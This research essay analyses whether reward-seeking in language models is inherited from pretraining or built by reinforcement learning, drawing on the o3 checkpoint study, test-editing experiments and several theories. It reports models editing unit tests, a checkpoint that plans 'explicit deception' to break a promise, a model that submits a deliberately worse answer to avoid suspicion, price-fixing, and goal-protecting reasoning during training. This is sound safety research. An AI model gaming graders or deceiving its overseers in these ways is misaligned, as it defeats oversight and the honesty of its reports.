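OpenAI supplied four checkpoints, from early to late, of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. The study compared four parties: the grader, users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The law was fictional and served as a control, because a coding model has little reason to care about it. The researchers tested three style choices, which were loops or comprehensions, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two opposite sets of documents.

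The grader's average lead over users, leadership and the law across 14 sets of coding tasks grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps changed comparatively little or not at all when the documents set those three parties against one another. Reinforcement learning had therefore not made the model more responsive to everyone's wishes.

This control does not by itself rule out the possibility that later checkpoints were only better at remembering the documents. Suppose that the early checkpoint already had a mild preference for the grader and no preference among the others. Better memory would then make the mild preference show up more strongly and leave the other gaps near zero, which is the pattern the researchers saw. They separately examined this explanation and the possibility that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to recall the documents. None of the alternatives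 they considered, including these two, adequately explained the rise.

The rise was steep on the short Python tasks and on a task that involved breaking a promise. It was smaller on more realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, where for some pairs it was uncertain or slightly negative. The researchers don't know why. The tasks with smaller rises may bring out less reward-seeking, or the models may recall the documents less often while doing them.

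### A promise to a supervisor

A preference for double quotation marks does no harm, so the researchers also tested honesty. One copy of a checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although they needed it to finish the job. These are the shares of attempts in which they broke the promise, with the effect on the odds worked out from them:

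| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so nearly all of the change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. A simple habit of finishing tasks would explain the high starting rate, but not why a belief about the grader cut it to 9%. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate, probably because they discussed honesty so much. This is another reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original.

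In one attempt by a late copy, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then worked out that admitting defeat would fail the unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. It called its plan "explicit deception". The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way. They found the same pattern in a task where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports. The two early copies behaved similarly, but the two late copies behaved very differently.

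In safety testing, a developer who saw the late checkpoint keep its promise 91% of the time might conclude that it was honest, when its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. Attempts to train good traits face the same problem. OpenAI's trait-trained model may have become more honest, or it may have learned that OpenAI's graders reward honesty. Applying the two-copy method to that model and to the standard one would help show which.

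### From test-editing to graders in general

Redwood Research had separately trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks graded only by unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then applied their method to the trained models and the original versions, using the same documents as before.

When the models chose between loops and comprehensions in short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS-120B to 86 in the version that hacked. For Kimi, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that GPT-OSS-120B adopted reward-seeking faster and wrote about it more openly. The Kimi comparison may also understate the effect, because the documents described an OpenAI grader and Kimi comes from a different company.

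None of the documents mentioned test files or any other exploit. The GPT-OSS model changed its loops because a grader favored comprehensions, which it would have had no reason to do if it had learned only to edit tests. It seems to have learned something more general about pleasing graders.

That doesn't mean it became malicious. Yudelson and Ivanov also trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 to hack and found almost no wider misalignment. A model may be able to strongly seek reward without showing the malice seen in emergent misalignment. Running both the reward-seeking test and the misalignment tests on the same hacking model would check this directly.

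### Reward as an end and reward as a means

A *terminal* reward-seeker treats reward or the grader's approval as an end in itself. An *instrumental* reward-seeker pursues approval to serve some other aim, such as keeping developers from modifying it or gaining influence later. Both adapt when their beliefs about the grader change, so the two-copy method can't distinguish them.

Terminal and instrumental reward-seekers should behave differently once their scores have no consequences for them. Suppose the coding model comes to believe that its developers will never retrain it and that nobody will act on its scores. A terminal reward-seeker might still try for a high score, but an instrumental one would no longer have a reason to.

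The distinction also affects where the model's goals might have come from. Training could plausibly produce a terminal desire for reward, but an instrumental reward-seeker wants reward as a means to a further aim, which the grader may never have rewarded. If both motives earn the same reward, which one the model learns depends largely on the prior, as in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. Reward could have made o3 sensitive to its grader even if the aim behind that sensitivity came from somewhere else.

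### Did reward strengthen this tendency or build it?

The early checkpoint already tended to favor what the grader would reward, but it had been through part of the reinforcement learning run. The study therefore shows that reward-seeking grew during reinforcement learning, but not whether the tendency existed beforehand. The results are consistent with reinforcement learning either creating the tendency or selecting it from pretraining.

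On one account, reinforcement learning only made more common a kind of reasoning that the model had already learned in pretraining. Pretraining text describes many students who guess what an examiner wants, employees who work to a performance target, and programmers who read the test suite before they write any code. It also includes much discussion of how AI companies grade their models. A network that can continue all this text can already represent a grader and someone who tries to please it.

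On the other account, the base model had the components of reward-seeking but no general tendency to seek reward. A base model can write about a student who wants a high mark without a grader having any special influence on the rest of what it writes. Reinforcement learning would then have created a lasting connection, across many kinds of task, between the model's beliefs about its own grader and its behavior.

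We can't tell which of these accounts is right from how often the model mentions graders. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, such reasoning was already common at the early checkpoint and had hardly increased by the late one. Both checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of attempts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Yet the effect of beliefs about the grader grew sharply between the two checkpoints, at least on some tasks. This suggests that training changed how much the beliefs mattered as well as how often they came up. But Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier work on the same run in which reasoning about graders became more common, so the answer may depend on the tasks.

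Models can also reason without writing it down. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues summarize, the model's activations differ between environments that are easier and harder to hack. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. The representation was therefore helping the model score well, which explains why training would strengthen it, but we can't tell from this result whether it existed before reinforcement learning.

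Bronson Schoen, one of the o3 study's researchers, reports that in agentic coding tasks, models reason about a literal "grader" and search for it, and that this grader doesn't seem to stand for a human authority. The models also speculate about the likely graders for various kinds of task, and they don't strictly separate graded situations from ungraded ones. These observations slightly favor the second account, because a concept learned from stories about teachers and bosses would probably look more human. But pretraining text also includes many programs that grade other programs.

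### What to measure in the base model

Researchers could estimate a starting rate by sampling the base model on the same coding tasks and counting the attempts that include reasoning about a grader. If none of 10,000 attempts did, the true rate would probably be below about 3 in 10,000. That wouldn't prove that reinforcement learning created the tendency, because a rare combination can consist of common parts, as in the 50-step task. Researchers would also need to count how often the base model takes each step separately, such as noticing the tests, asking what they check, and prioritizing passing them over the user's request.

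A better measurement would separate how often a model considers the grader from what it does once it has. Roughly,

$$\text{share of attempts that follow the grader} = P(\text{considers}) \times P(\text{follows} \mid \text{considers})$$

Suppose a base model considers the grader in 2% of its attempts and follows it in 90% of those, while the trained model considers it in 80% and still follows it in 90% of those. The share of attempts in which the model follows the grader would rise from 1.8% to 72%, entirely because existing reasoning became more common. If the base model instead considered the grader as often as the trained model but usually ignored it, training would have created or greatly strengthened the link between the model's beliefs about the grader and its actions.

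Researchers could estimate the last factor without waiting for rare samples by training two copies of the base model on the opposing documents and starting each attempt with a sentence about how the program will be scored. The sentence would have to be neutral. If it included an intention to please the grader, any competent predictor of text would continue in keeping with that intention, and the test would show only that the base model can portray such a character.

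Comparing activations would also help. Wu and Tang found that the direction for taking shortcuts barely changed while their models learned to hack. Researchers could look for a direction in the base model that represents what the grader rewards, and check whether strengthening it makes the model act on its beliefs about the grader. If it did, that would suggest the mechanism predated reinforcement learning. If the late checkpoint relied on a representation with no counterpart in the base model, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning had built something new.

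Determining whether the orientation is *lasting* requires testing the trained model in other settings. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, and they measured it mostly on short programming problems. A model might follow its grader when it sees unit tests but follow its users in ordinary conversation. Their method also needed a lot of adjustment to give reliable results, so a gap of zero in a base model could mean that the model hadn't learned what the documents said.

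A more basic difficulty is finding a suitable base model. In the December 2026 lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) doubts whether a "true base model", with minimal ability to reason step by step, still exists either publicly or inside the companies. Developers now include worked reasoning in the training text used before reinforcement learning. If earlier reward-trained models wrote some of that reasoning, a new model could learn reward-seeking from it before receiving any reward itself. The new model would then have inherited a tendency that reward may have created in its predecessor.

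### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

As Alex Turner has argued, a model can earn high reward without ever considering reward. It could learn separate good habits for each environment (a task or family of tasks, together with its grader). In *Physics of RL*, an early 2026 essay, Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research asks when a model would instead learn to reason about reward.

Meinke's model sorts every attempt into one of two groups, depending on whether the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning. Like the earlier single-task equations, it makes the better-paid group more common, but it also lets the model improve at both approaches. The result depends on three quantities as well as the prior:

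- The *skill gap* is how much more often reward-seeking attempts succeed than other attempts do at the start.
- *Learnability* is how fast each approach improves with practice. The more often the model uses an approach, the more practice it gets.
- *Transfer* is how much of what the model learns in one environment carries over to others.

Both approaches can eventually reach the same top score, so reward-seeking is never necessary. The outcome depends on which approach becomes dominant before the other catches up.

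Suppose the coding model always faces the same kind of program. It could seek reward by working out each time what the grader checks, or it could learn a habit that works for this kind of program. It ends up seeking reward if reward-seeking starts with a large enough advantage and the habit develops slowly. This can also happen without an initial advantage if reward-seeking improves much faster than the habit. If the habit develops quickly, reward-seeking loses its advantage while it is still rare, and the model ends up with the habit.

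Training in more environments can favor reward-seeking over local habits. Asking what the grader will check can help in both a coding task and a medical conversation, but a habit of editing a particular test file is no use in the conversation. When the environments in Meinke's model are all equally similar, the many-environment model behaves exactly like the single-environment one, except that everything that transfers is learned faster. If reward-seeking transfers well and local habits don't, adding environments speeds up only reward-seeking.

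This leads to the essay's main prediction, that a rarer tendency needs more diverse training to become dominant. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the number of environments that reward-seeking needs forms a roughly straight line against its prior, so each tenfold drop in the prior multiplies that number by about the same factor. Under the update rule in Geodesic's model, the factor would be about ten, because a tendency that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to spread, and with many environments the help it gets from transfer grows roughly in proportion to their number.

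Meinke also simulated environments that varied in their similarity to one another, starting skill and ease of learning. More diversity still led to more reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills.

Much of the argument depends on these conditions. Reward-seeking gives an advantage only if the language model can guess what the grader will reward, which requires a capable model and a predictable grader. Penalties for long reasoning would work against it. The theoretical model also assumes that getting better at the task itself doesn't help reward-seeking. This is unrealistic, since knowing what a test checks is little use to a language model that can't program. Meinke notes that allowing such help would make reward-seeking win more easily. One commenter on the essay objected that if reward-seeking merely borrows the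 skills a model has learned for each task, the model may have no reason to learn reward-seeking as well. The commenter also observed that wide transfer is not special to reward-seeking, since arithmetic transfers widely too. Diverse training should favor any widely useful way of thinking, including honest problem-solving.

The o3 study can't confirm the prediction, because it followed a single run and didn't vary the number of environments. Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment gives a small reason to doubt it, since one of their explanations for the lack of wider misbehavior is that varied environments taught the model a collection of separate tricks. But they were measuring misalignment, and a reward-seeker might have passed their tests.

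Meinke thinks analyzing existing large runs would be hopeless because nobody could check the assumptions one at a time. Meinke instead proposes small experiments in which reward-seeking has a known advantage, using models fine-tuned to start with different amounts of it. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should need a smaller initial boost to take over in runs with more environments.

### The same amount of training, spread more widely

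In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and report tests of it across several training pipelines and models. They want to use measurements to settle arguments that researchers have so far conducted mostly in words, and to find the cause of an unwanted trait so that developers can address it directly.

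The framework predicts that more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, even when total computation stays fixed. Keeping computation fixed matters because adding environments usually means training for longer, which could itself explain an increase in reward-seeking.

A simple calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose that a developer can afford 100,000 updates and divides them equally among $N$ environments. Half of what the model learns about reward-seeking in one environment carries over to each of the others, while local habits don't carry over at all. In any one environment, reward-seeking then gets the benefit of

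$$\frac{100{,}000}{N}\left[1 + 0.5\,(N-1)\right]$$

updates, and the local habit gets $100{,}000/N$:

| Environments | Updates benefiting reward-seeking | Updates benefiting a local habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 55,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 50,500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 50,050 | 100 |

When training is spread across more environments, the model practices reward-seeking about half as much and a habit specific to one environment hardly at all. It still has to do well in every environment, so reward-seeking gains a growing advantage.

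Developers already train on a great variety of tasks. Lambert estimates that current agentic training uses about a million environments and that, on balance, more computation goes into reinforcement learning than into pretraining. The count probably overstates the variety, since a thousand programming tasks with the same kind of unit test might all teach the same narrow habit. If the prediction holds, developers face a difficult choice, because variety is a standard remedy for models that learn narrow tricks but would also encourage the tendency that makes a model's good behavior depend on its grader. Adding cases where the grader's scores differ from what the developer wants wouldn't help if the model is rewarded for correctly guessing how the grader will score.

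### When a model reasons about its own training

All of these calculations assume that the model produces a range of behavior and that reward selects from it. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported a complication in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

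This matters because a model learns only from what it tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motives the reward evaluates. The paper uses "motives" to mean features inside the network that guide behavior, and makes no claim about feelings. We can usually think of exploration as random, but a model that reasons about the effects of training can influence it.

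Suppose the coding model would edit the tests in 5% of its attempts. A group of eight attempts would include a test edit about 34% of the time, and training would soon reinforce it. Now suppose the model usually reasons that cheating here would teach future versions to cheat, and so edits the tests in only 0.1% of attempts. The chance that a group includes an edit falls to about 0.8%. Cheating earns the same reward in both cases, but training has far fewer chances to reinforce it when the model usually refrains.

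The restraint may not be stable. When the model does cheat on an attempt, that attempt may earn more reward than the honest ones, and the update will then weaken the restraint slightly. The selection equations still apply, because reasoning about training is itself a pattern in the model's attempts. But the prior and the reward are no longer separate inputs, because how often the model tries a behavior now depends partly on what it expects reward to do.

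A model could use the same reasoning to protect a bad goal, by giving the answers it knows its graders expect so that training would not change the goal. This instrumental reward-seeking would make the goal's origin especially hard to trace, because the goal could have come from either pretraining or an earlier stage of reinforcement learning.

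## What misbehavior after reward training shows about theories of agents

Suppose a developer finishes training the coding model and finds that it edits tests. Agent theory would lead us to expect this, because editing tests is an easy way to get a high score. But we would also expect it if the model had learned the habit from programmers' code and reward had only made it more frequent. Which account the misbehavior supports depends on what the researchers changed and what they kept the same.

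### The cases side by side

The experiments can help answer three separate questions: where a tendency first came from, why it became common, and what it is directed at.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, repeated sampling | Neither prior nor reward | Ability, which isn't a goal in any sense | None of them |
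| Wang and colleagues, bad advice | Fine-tuning data | Behavior and the representation of a character | Where it came from |
| Tice and colleagues, documents about AI | Prior | Behavior | Where it came from |
| OpenAI, the same documents before reinforcement learning | Prior | Behavior | Where it came from |
| O'Brien and colleagues, quarantine mode | Prior | Behavior | Why it became common outside training |
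| Baines and colleagues, dispatchers | Prior and fine-tuning data | Behavior when two motives conflict | What it is directed at |
| Barzdukas and colleagues, Alice and Bob | Which questions earned reward | Behavior of planted characters | Why it became common |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, trait training | Reward | Behavior | Why it became common |
| Wu and Tang, test rewriting | Whether cheating could earn reward | Representation | Where it came from |
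| Højmark and colleagues, o3 | Length of training and beliefs about the grader | Behavior | What it is directed at |

The evidence is weakest on what a tendency is directed at. The dispatcher experiment mostly used supervised fine-tuning, and the o3 experiment can't distinguish a model whose goal is reward from one that pursues reward as a means to another goal. None of these studies varied both the prior and the reward. Baines and colleagues came closest, but they fine-tuned the model to imitate example answers instead of training it on scores.

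### Where the argument for inherited goals breaks

The argument's first premise was that reinforcement learning only raises the probability of behaviors already present in the base model. This is true of each update, but in the star-shaped puzzles, a model can finish a training run solving problems it had never solved in any sample. The premise is false in that case if "present" means that a behavior turns up in a realistic number of attempts. It holds if "present" means only that the model could already take each step, but then it rules out very little.

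The second premise, that goal-directed behavior is present in the base model, is true, but it is equally true of goals that would lead to the opposite behavior.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if we accept both premises. One problem is that the argument infers a model's goals from its abilities. Sampling a base model for correct answers shows whether it can produce them, which isn't enough to tell us what it will choose to do.

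The other problem is assuming that a behavior would have become common anyway because it was present before reward training. Two runs could start from the same checkpoint, which edits tests in 1% of its attempts. If one run's checker accepts edited tests and the other's rejects them, test-editing could spread to almost every attempt in the first run and disappear in the second. Its presence at the start can't explain this difference, because it was equally common in both runs. OpenAI's trait study is a real example, in which different rewards gave two models from one checkpoint different levels of honesty.

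Even if reward explains why a tendency spread, it may not have supplied the tendency's content. People who attribute everything to reward can overlook this.

The argument does work in the narrower case where two motives earn the same reward throughout training, because the prior then largely determines which one the model ends up with. But this doesn't show that a model's goals in general come from pretraining.

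### The comparison with natural selection

Biologists distinguish the origin of a trait from its spread. In early nineteenth-century England, nearly all peppered moths were pale. A mutation produced a dark form, which birds had more trouble seeing on trees blackened by soot, and by the end of the century almost all the moths around Manchester were dark. Although the dark form came from a mutation, it became common through selection, which favored dark moths because of the soot.

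The comparison with natural selection also shows how a process that only reweights existing behaviors can produce new ones. Selection only changes how common existing variants are in any one generation, but over many generations it produced eyes, because each small improvement spread and later mutations built on it. Reinforcement learning can do something similar when a model masters short tasks and then attempts longer ones made of the same steps.

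Useless traits can also spread by association, as when a gene becomes common because it sits close to a favored gene on a chromosome. Alice's refusals spread in much the same way, because they belonged to the character that answered the rewarded questions. Barzdukas and colleagues also built a version with six labels. Training on three of them, such as A, D and F, taught the model to refuse questions with the other three.

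Unlike mutations, which arise without regard to what would be useful, a base model's behaviors come from text by people who were pursuing goals. A single attempt by the model can therefore contain a whole plan. Reinforcement learning may need far fewer steps than evolution to reach purposeful behavior, and that behavior will often look human. This makes inheritance from text more plausible than the comparison with evolution alone would suggest.

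A language model's tendencies also differ from individuals in a population because they all share the same parameters. Strengthening one can therefore change others that the model never showed in training, as when rewarding honesty about health reduced cheating in code. GLM-5.3 also sometimes anticipated selection, which moths can't do, by reasoning about how its actions would shape later models.

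### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

Alex Turner, who had led the work on the power-seeking theorem, published the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2022. It disputes the assumption that a trained agent will want the reward that trained it. In the algorithms developers use, reward is a number that sets the direction and size of an update. When the coding model's program passes, the update strengthens whatever computation led to that result. That computation could be careful debugging, use of a familiar pattern, or reasoning about the checker, and only the last has anything to do with wanting a high score.

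Turner applies this to wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. An agent that has never wireheaded has never been reinforced for it. An agent that understood the consequences might also avoid wireheading, because the updates that followed would change what it cares about. Turner allows that an agent might value reward to some degree, but argues that we shouldn't expect reward to be its main goal.

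To support the argument, Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin had been during training. It scored well without pursuing either the coin or the reward.

Turner's argument shows that models don't automatically come to seek reward. *Physics of RL* accepts this reasoning and asks when a model would pursue reward. Reward-seeking grew during o3's training, which shows that it can develop in practice.

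Redwood Research gives another reason to expect reward-seeking rather than scheming. A scheming model must be ready to stop pursuing a high score if the score no longer serves its further aim, which takes extra reasoning. The model may lose that reasoning if it never needs it during training.

Selection is also limited because training improves a model through small changes. A very high-scoring kind of agent may never appear if slightly less competent versions of it score badly. For example, a model that lies clumsily may lose so much reward that training eliminates lying before the model gets good at it. So the fact that an agent would score highest does not by itself show that training will produce it.

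### What happens to agent theory's predictions

On the reweighting view, an agent comes to care about reward only if it first acts on thoughts about reward often enough for training to strengthen them. A language model can meet this condition more easily than the coin-collecting agent, which started with no concept of a grader, because it has read about examiners, test suites and reinforcement learning. Pretraining could therefore make reward-seeking more likely.

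It also isn't obvious which quantity the model would care about. Reinforcement learning can score an action taken at step $t$ by its return, the sum of the rewards from then on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. As Redwood Research points out, developers usually give language models a single reward at the end of an attempt. With this setup, a model that wants the best return for its current action behaves just like one that wants the best score for the whole attempt. A third possibility is a model that wants developers to deploy it, and would give up some reward if necessary. We can't tell which of these to expect from the statement "the agent maximizes reward", and where they earn equal scores, the outcome depends on the prior.

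Højmark and colleagues summarize an example from Anthropic's Claude Mythos system card that is hard to classify. A model got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This fits both an agent protecting its eventual reward and one that mainly wants to avoid being caught. A student with a stolen answer sheet might do the same, so the model could also have learned the behavior from human text.

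**The agent seeks power and resources.** The power-seeking theorem is about optimal policies for randomly chosen rewards. A language model's policy isn't optimal, and its goals aren't random, since they start from what people write about. But people seek money and influence because these help with almost any goal, and a model could inherit that pattern from their writing without working out the reason for itself.

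Individual cases are difficult to interpret. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize a business's profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. An idealized agent with that goal might do the same, but many human businesses have also done these things. The case of a model that picked up a key after researchers had removed the locked door is more informative. The key was useless, so the model was probably following a learned association between keys and progress rather than reasoning about how to reach the target.

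A better test would use a resource that has no meaning in human text. Researchers could put a model in an invented world where touching a striped tile gives it more moves, then train separate copies on several unrelated goals. If most copies learned to seek striped tiles, associations inherited from pretraining would be a poor explanation.

Even an agent that plans well has reason to seek power only if it has time to use it. Redwood Research argues that a model seeking reward on its current episode would gain little from a takeover if the episode ends after one short task. If the model treats its whole deployment as a single episode, taking over could become worthwhile. The general prediction that such agents seek power therefore depends on what the model counts as an episode, which training may leave open.

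**The reward matters more than the starting point.** This prediction is most accurate when the reward clearly favors one behavior, the model tries that behavior regularly, and training is long. In Geodesic's calculations, reward hacking eventually dominates from any starting point where the model has some chance of doing it. The prediction fails when different motives earn the same reward.

### Systems that never read human text

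Networks that learned chess and Go from random starting parameters show that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behavior without any text to learn it from. Part of their planning came from a search procedure, written by engineers, that examined possible continuations before each move, but the networks learned to judge positions and moves through training. These results don't show that reinforcement learning creates goal-directed behavior in a language model, which already has other ways to score well.

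Reward isn't the only influence on behavior even in simpler agents that learn from no human text. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learned to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes, and in the other episodes it was equally likely to be anywhere. The network first learned to move up and left at random. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Later, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was.

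If training had stopped in the middle stage, the agent would have behaved as though its goal were the corner. This apparent goal came from where the cheese usually was and the order in which the network learned things. The training data contained no writing about corners, and the reward was for cheese.

Elliott and colleagues explain the order with a theory of an idealized learner that trades performance against simplicity. In simplified form, after $n$ attempts the learner favors the policy with the lowest value of

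$$nG + \lambda \ln n$$

where $G$ is the policy's regret, meaning how far its average reward falls short of the best possible, and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 5, while a better one has no regret and a complexity of 20. The simple policy wins until about 1,040 attempts, when its lost reward outweighs its simplicity. The real network followed this pattern, with regret dropping sharply at the same points in training where estimated complexity rose.

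A preference for simple policies is a prior that comes from neither the pretraining text nor the reward. If a language model learns the general rule "do what the grader wants" because it is simpler than many separate habits, then describing the rule only as inherited from pretraining or created by reward omits an important part of the explanation, the preference for simplicity.

### How much misbehavior alone should change our minds

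On the "created" hypothesis, reward would have made a tendency to cheat common whatever the model had read. On the "inherited" hypothesis, that tendency depends on particular pretraining text. This is a simplification, since both text and reward could be necessary, but it lets us compare the strength of different kinds of evidence.

Suppose we start out thinking the two equally likely. We then learn that a reward-trained model cheats, which had a probability of 0.6 if the tendency was created and 0.5 if it was inherited. These numbers are invented, but they should be close together because both hypotheses lead us to expect cheating. Bayes' rule gives

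$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.5} \approx 55\%$$

for the created hypothesis, so we have hardly learned anything.

Now suppose that researchers train a second model with the same reward but without the suspect text, and it cheats just as much. Say this result had a probability of 0.6 if the tendency was created and only 0.1 if it was inherited. Multiplying the likelihoods, on the assumption that the two results are independent given either hypothesis, we get

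$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 88\%.$$

Almost all the evidence comes from the second observation, which controlled the prior. It alone would have brought the probability to 86%. We would need about ten independent reports of misbehavior to provide as much evidence, and reports about similar models trained on similar text are far from independent.

If the second model had cheated less, the likelihood of that result would have been 0.4 if reinforcement learning creates goals and 0.9 if it selects them from pretraining. The probability that it creates them would then have fallen to about 35%.

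### Two kinds of text, two checkers

The most informative experiment would vary both the prior and the reward. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on documents about careful programmers and another on documents about programmers who cut corners. Each copy would then go through reinforcement learning twice, once with a checker that accepts edited tests and once with a checker that rejects them. Five random seeds for each combination would make 20 runs. Checkpoints saved throughout each run would show how the results changed with more training.

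Suppose the two kinds of text lead the model to edit tests in 0.1% and 5% of attempts before reinforcement learning. Honest work earns an average of 0.8, an accepted edit earns 1 and a rejected edit earns 0. Using the replicator equation from earlier, with short training lasting 10 units of time and long training 50, the shares of attempts that edit the tests would be:

| Text | Checker | Start | After short training | After long training |
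|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmers | Accepts edits | 0.1% | 0.7% | 96% |
| Corner-cutting programmers | Accepts edits | 5% | 28% | 99.9% |
| Careful programmers | Rejects edits | 0.1% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| Corner-cutting programmers | Rejects edits | 5% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

We'd expect this if the prior and the reward combine as the selection calculations suggest. The text makes a big difference early in training with the lenient checker, but that difference almost disappears later. If only the prior mattered, changing the checker would have no lasting effect. If only the reward mattered, the two kinds of text would give similar results for each checker as soon as training had a substantial effect.

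The selection view and the view that only reward matters predict nearly the same test-editing behavior after long training. To tell them apart, the researchers would also need to track a behavior that doesn't affect the reward. As a harmless version, Geodesic proposes fine-tuning a model to call bugs "goblins" in its reasoning in some share of its attempts. If that habit doesn't affect the score, the selection view implies that its initial frequency should still matter after long training. The researchers could run the same check on lying to a colleague outside the coding tasks, which is closer to what people worry about.

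Researchers would need to train with several random seeds, because chance differences between runs can look like an effect of the prior. If runs with the same text and checker differ by 30 percentage points, a 20-point gap between single runs with different texts is weak evidence of such an effect. Researchers would also have to run the two-copy test of beliefs about the grader on the finished models, since they can't tell from the frequency of test-editing what the editing is aimed at.

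Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Barzdukas and colleagues trained one starting model on two sets of questions, with five seeds, but they had planted the characters themselves. OpenAI's trait study also used one checkpoint with different rewards. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later checkpoints from a single run, so the prior and the reward stayed the same.

Longer reinforcement learning seems to affect some tendencies differently from others. OpenAI's study of documents about AI compared models with three different priors, trained with the same reward, and measured their behavior as training continued. On the questions closest to the documents, the model that had read about badly behaved AI first improved and then got worse. On the conversational tests, behavior generally improved with more training, whatever the model had read. The exception was blackmail, which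 did not improve, and the model that had read about well-behaved AI did better on that test than the one that had read about badly behaved AI.

Combining these studies can't replace the missing experiment, because they used different models, rewards and tests, any of which could explain a difference in their results.

### What safety work should change

If a tendency depends mainly on the prior, developers should look for it before reinforcement learning begins. They could count how often the checkpoint edits tests and look for the representations involved. Marks and colleagues are hopeful about such audits because inherited misbehavior should come from recognizable traits, such as resentment or paranoia, that researchers can study in ordinary text. But they warn that current tools may find inherited representations more easily than new ones. An audit could then look reassuring because it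 missed the representations that training had created.

Developers could also try to change the checkpoint. Geodesic wants models that never try misaligned reasoning, but also models that resist learning it when training rewards it and don't carry it into new situations if they do learn it. The group is testing this by preparing large open models and then putting them through reinforcement learning as agents. However, *Constitutional midtraining* found that training 120-billion-parameter models on the values in Anthropic's constitution could improve the values they expressed by default, but that the advantage did not persist under pressure or conflicting demands.

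If reward is the main cause, developers need checkers that don't reward cheating and training tasks that resemble the work the model will do. For example, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to harmlessness training that had previously consisted of ordinary conversations. Even though the tools didn't help with the users' requests, adding the descriptions substantially reduced misbehavior in tests where the model could act on its own.

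Redwood Research argues that penalizing every visible sign of misbehavior might remove the reward-seekers that are easy to notice and leave models whose goals are more about staying in use, which would be harder to catch. Training on scenarios like those in a test can also make the test less informative. When Kutasov and colleagues trained this way, misbehavior fell on the blackmail-style tests but not on a separate audit. Developers therefore need some good measures of behavior that they never train against.

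For most tendencies, both the prior and the reward probably matter, and the amount of training affects which is easier to fix. Suppose cheating earns 0.2 more than honest work. At a penalty strength of 0.05, reward multiplies the odds of cheating by about 55, so making cheating 55 times rarer beforehand would cancel the effect. At a penalty strength of 0.02, the factor is about 22,000, and fixing the checker would be much more practical. When two motives earn the same reward, better scoring of the behavior they share won't help. Developers would have to change the prior or add training situations in which the two motives lead to different actions.
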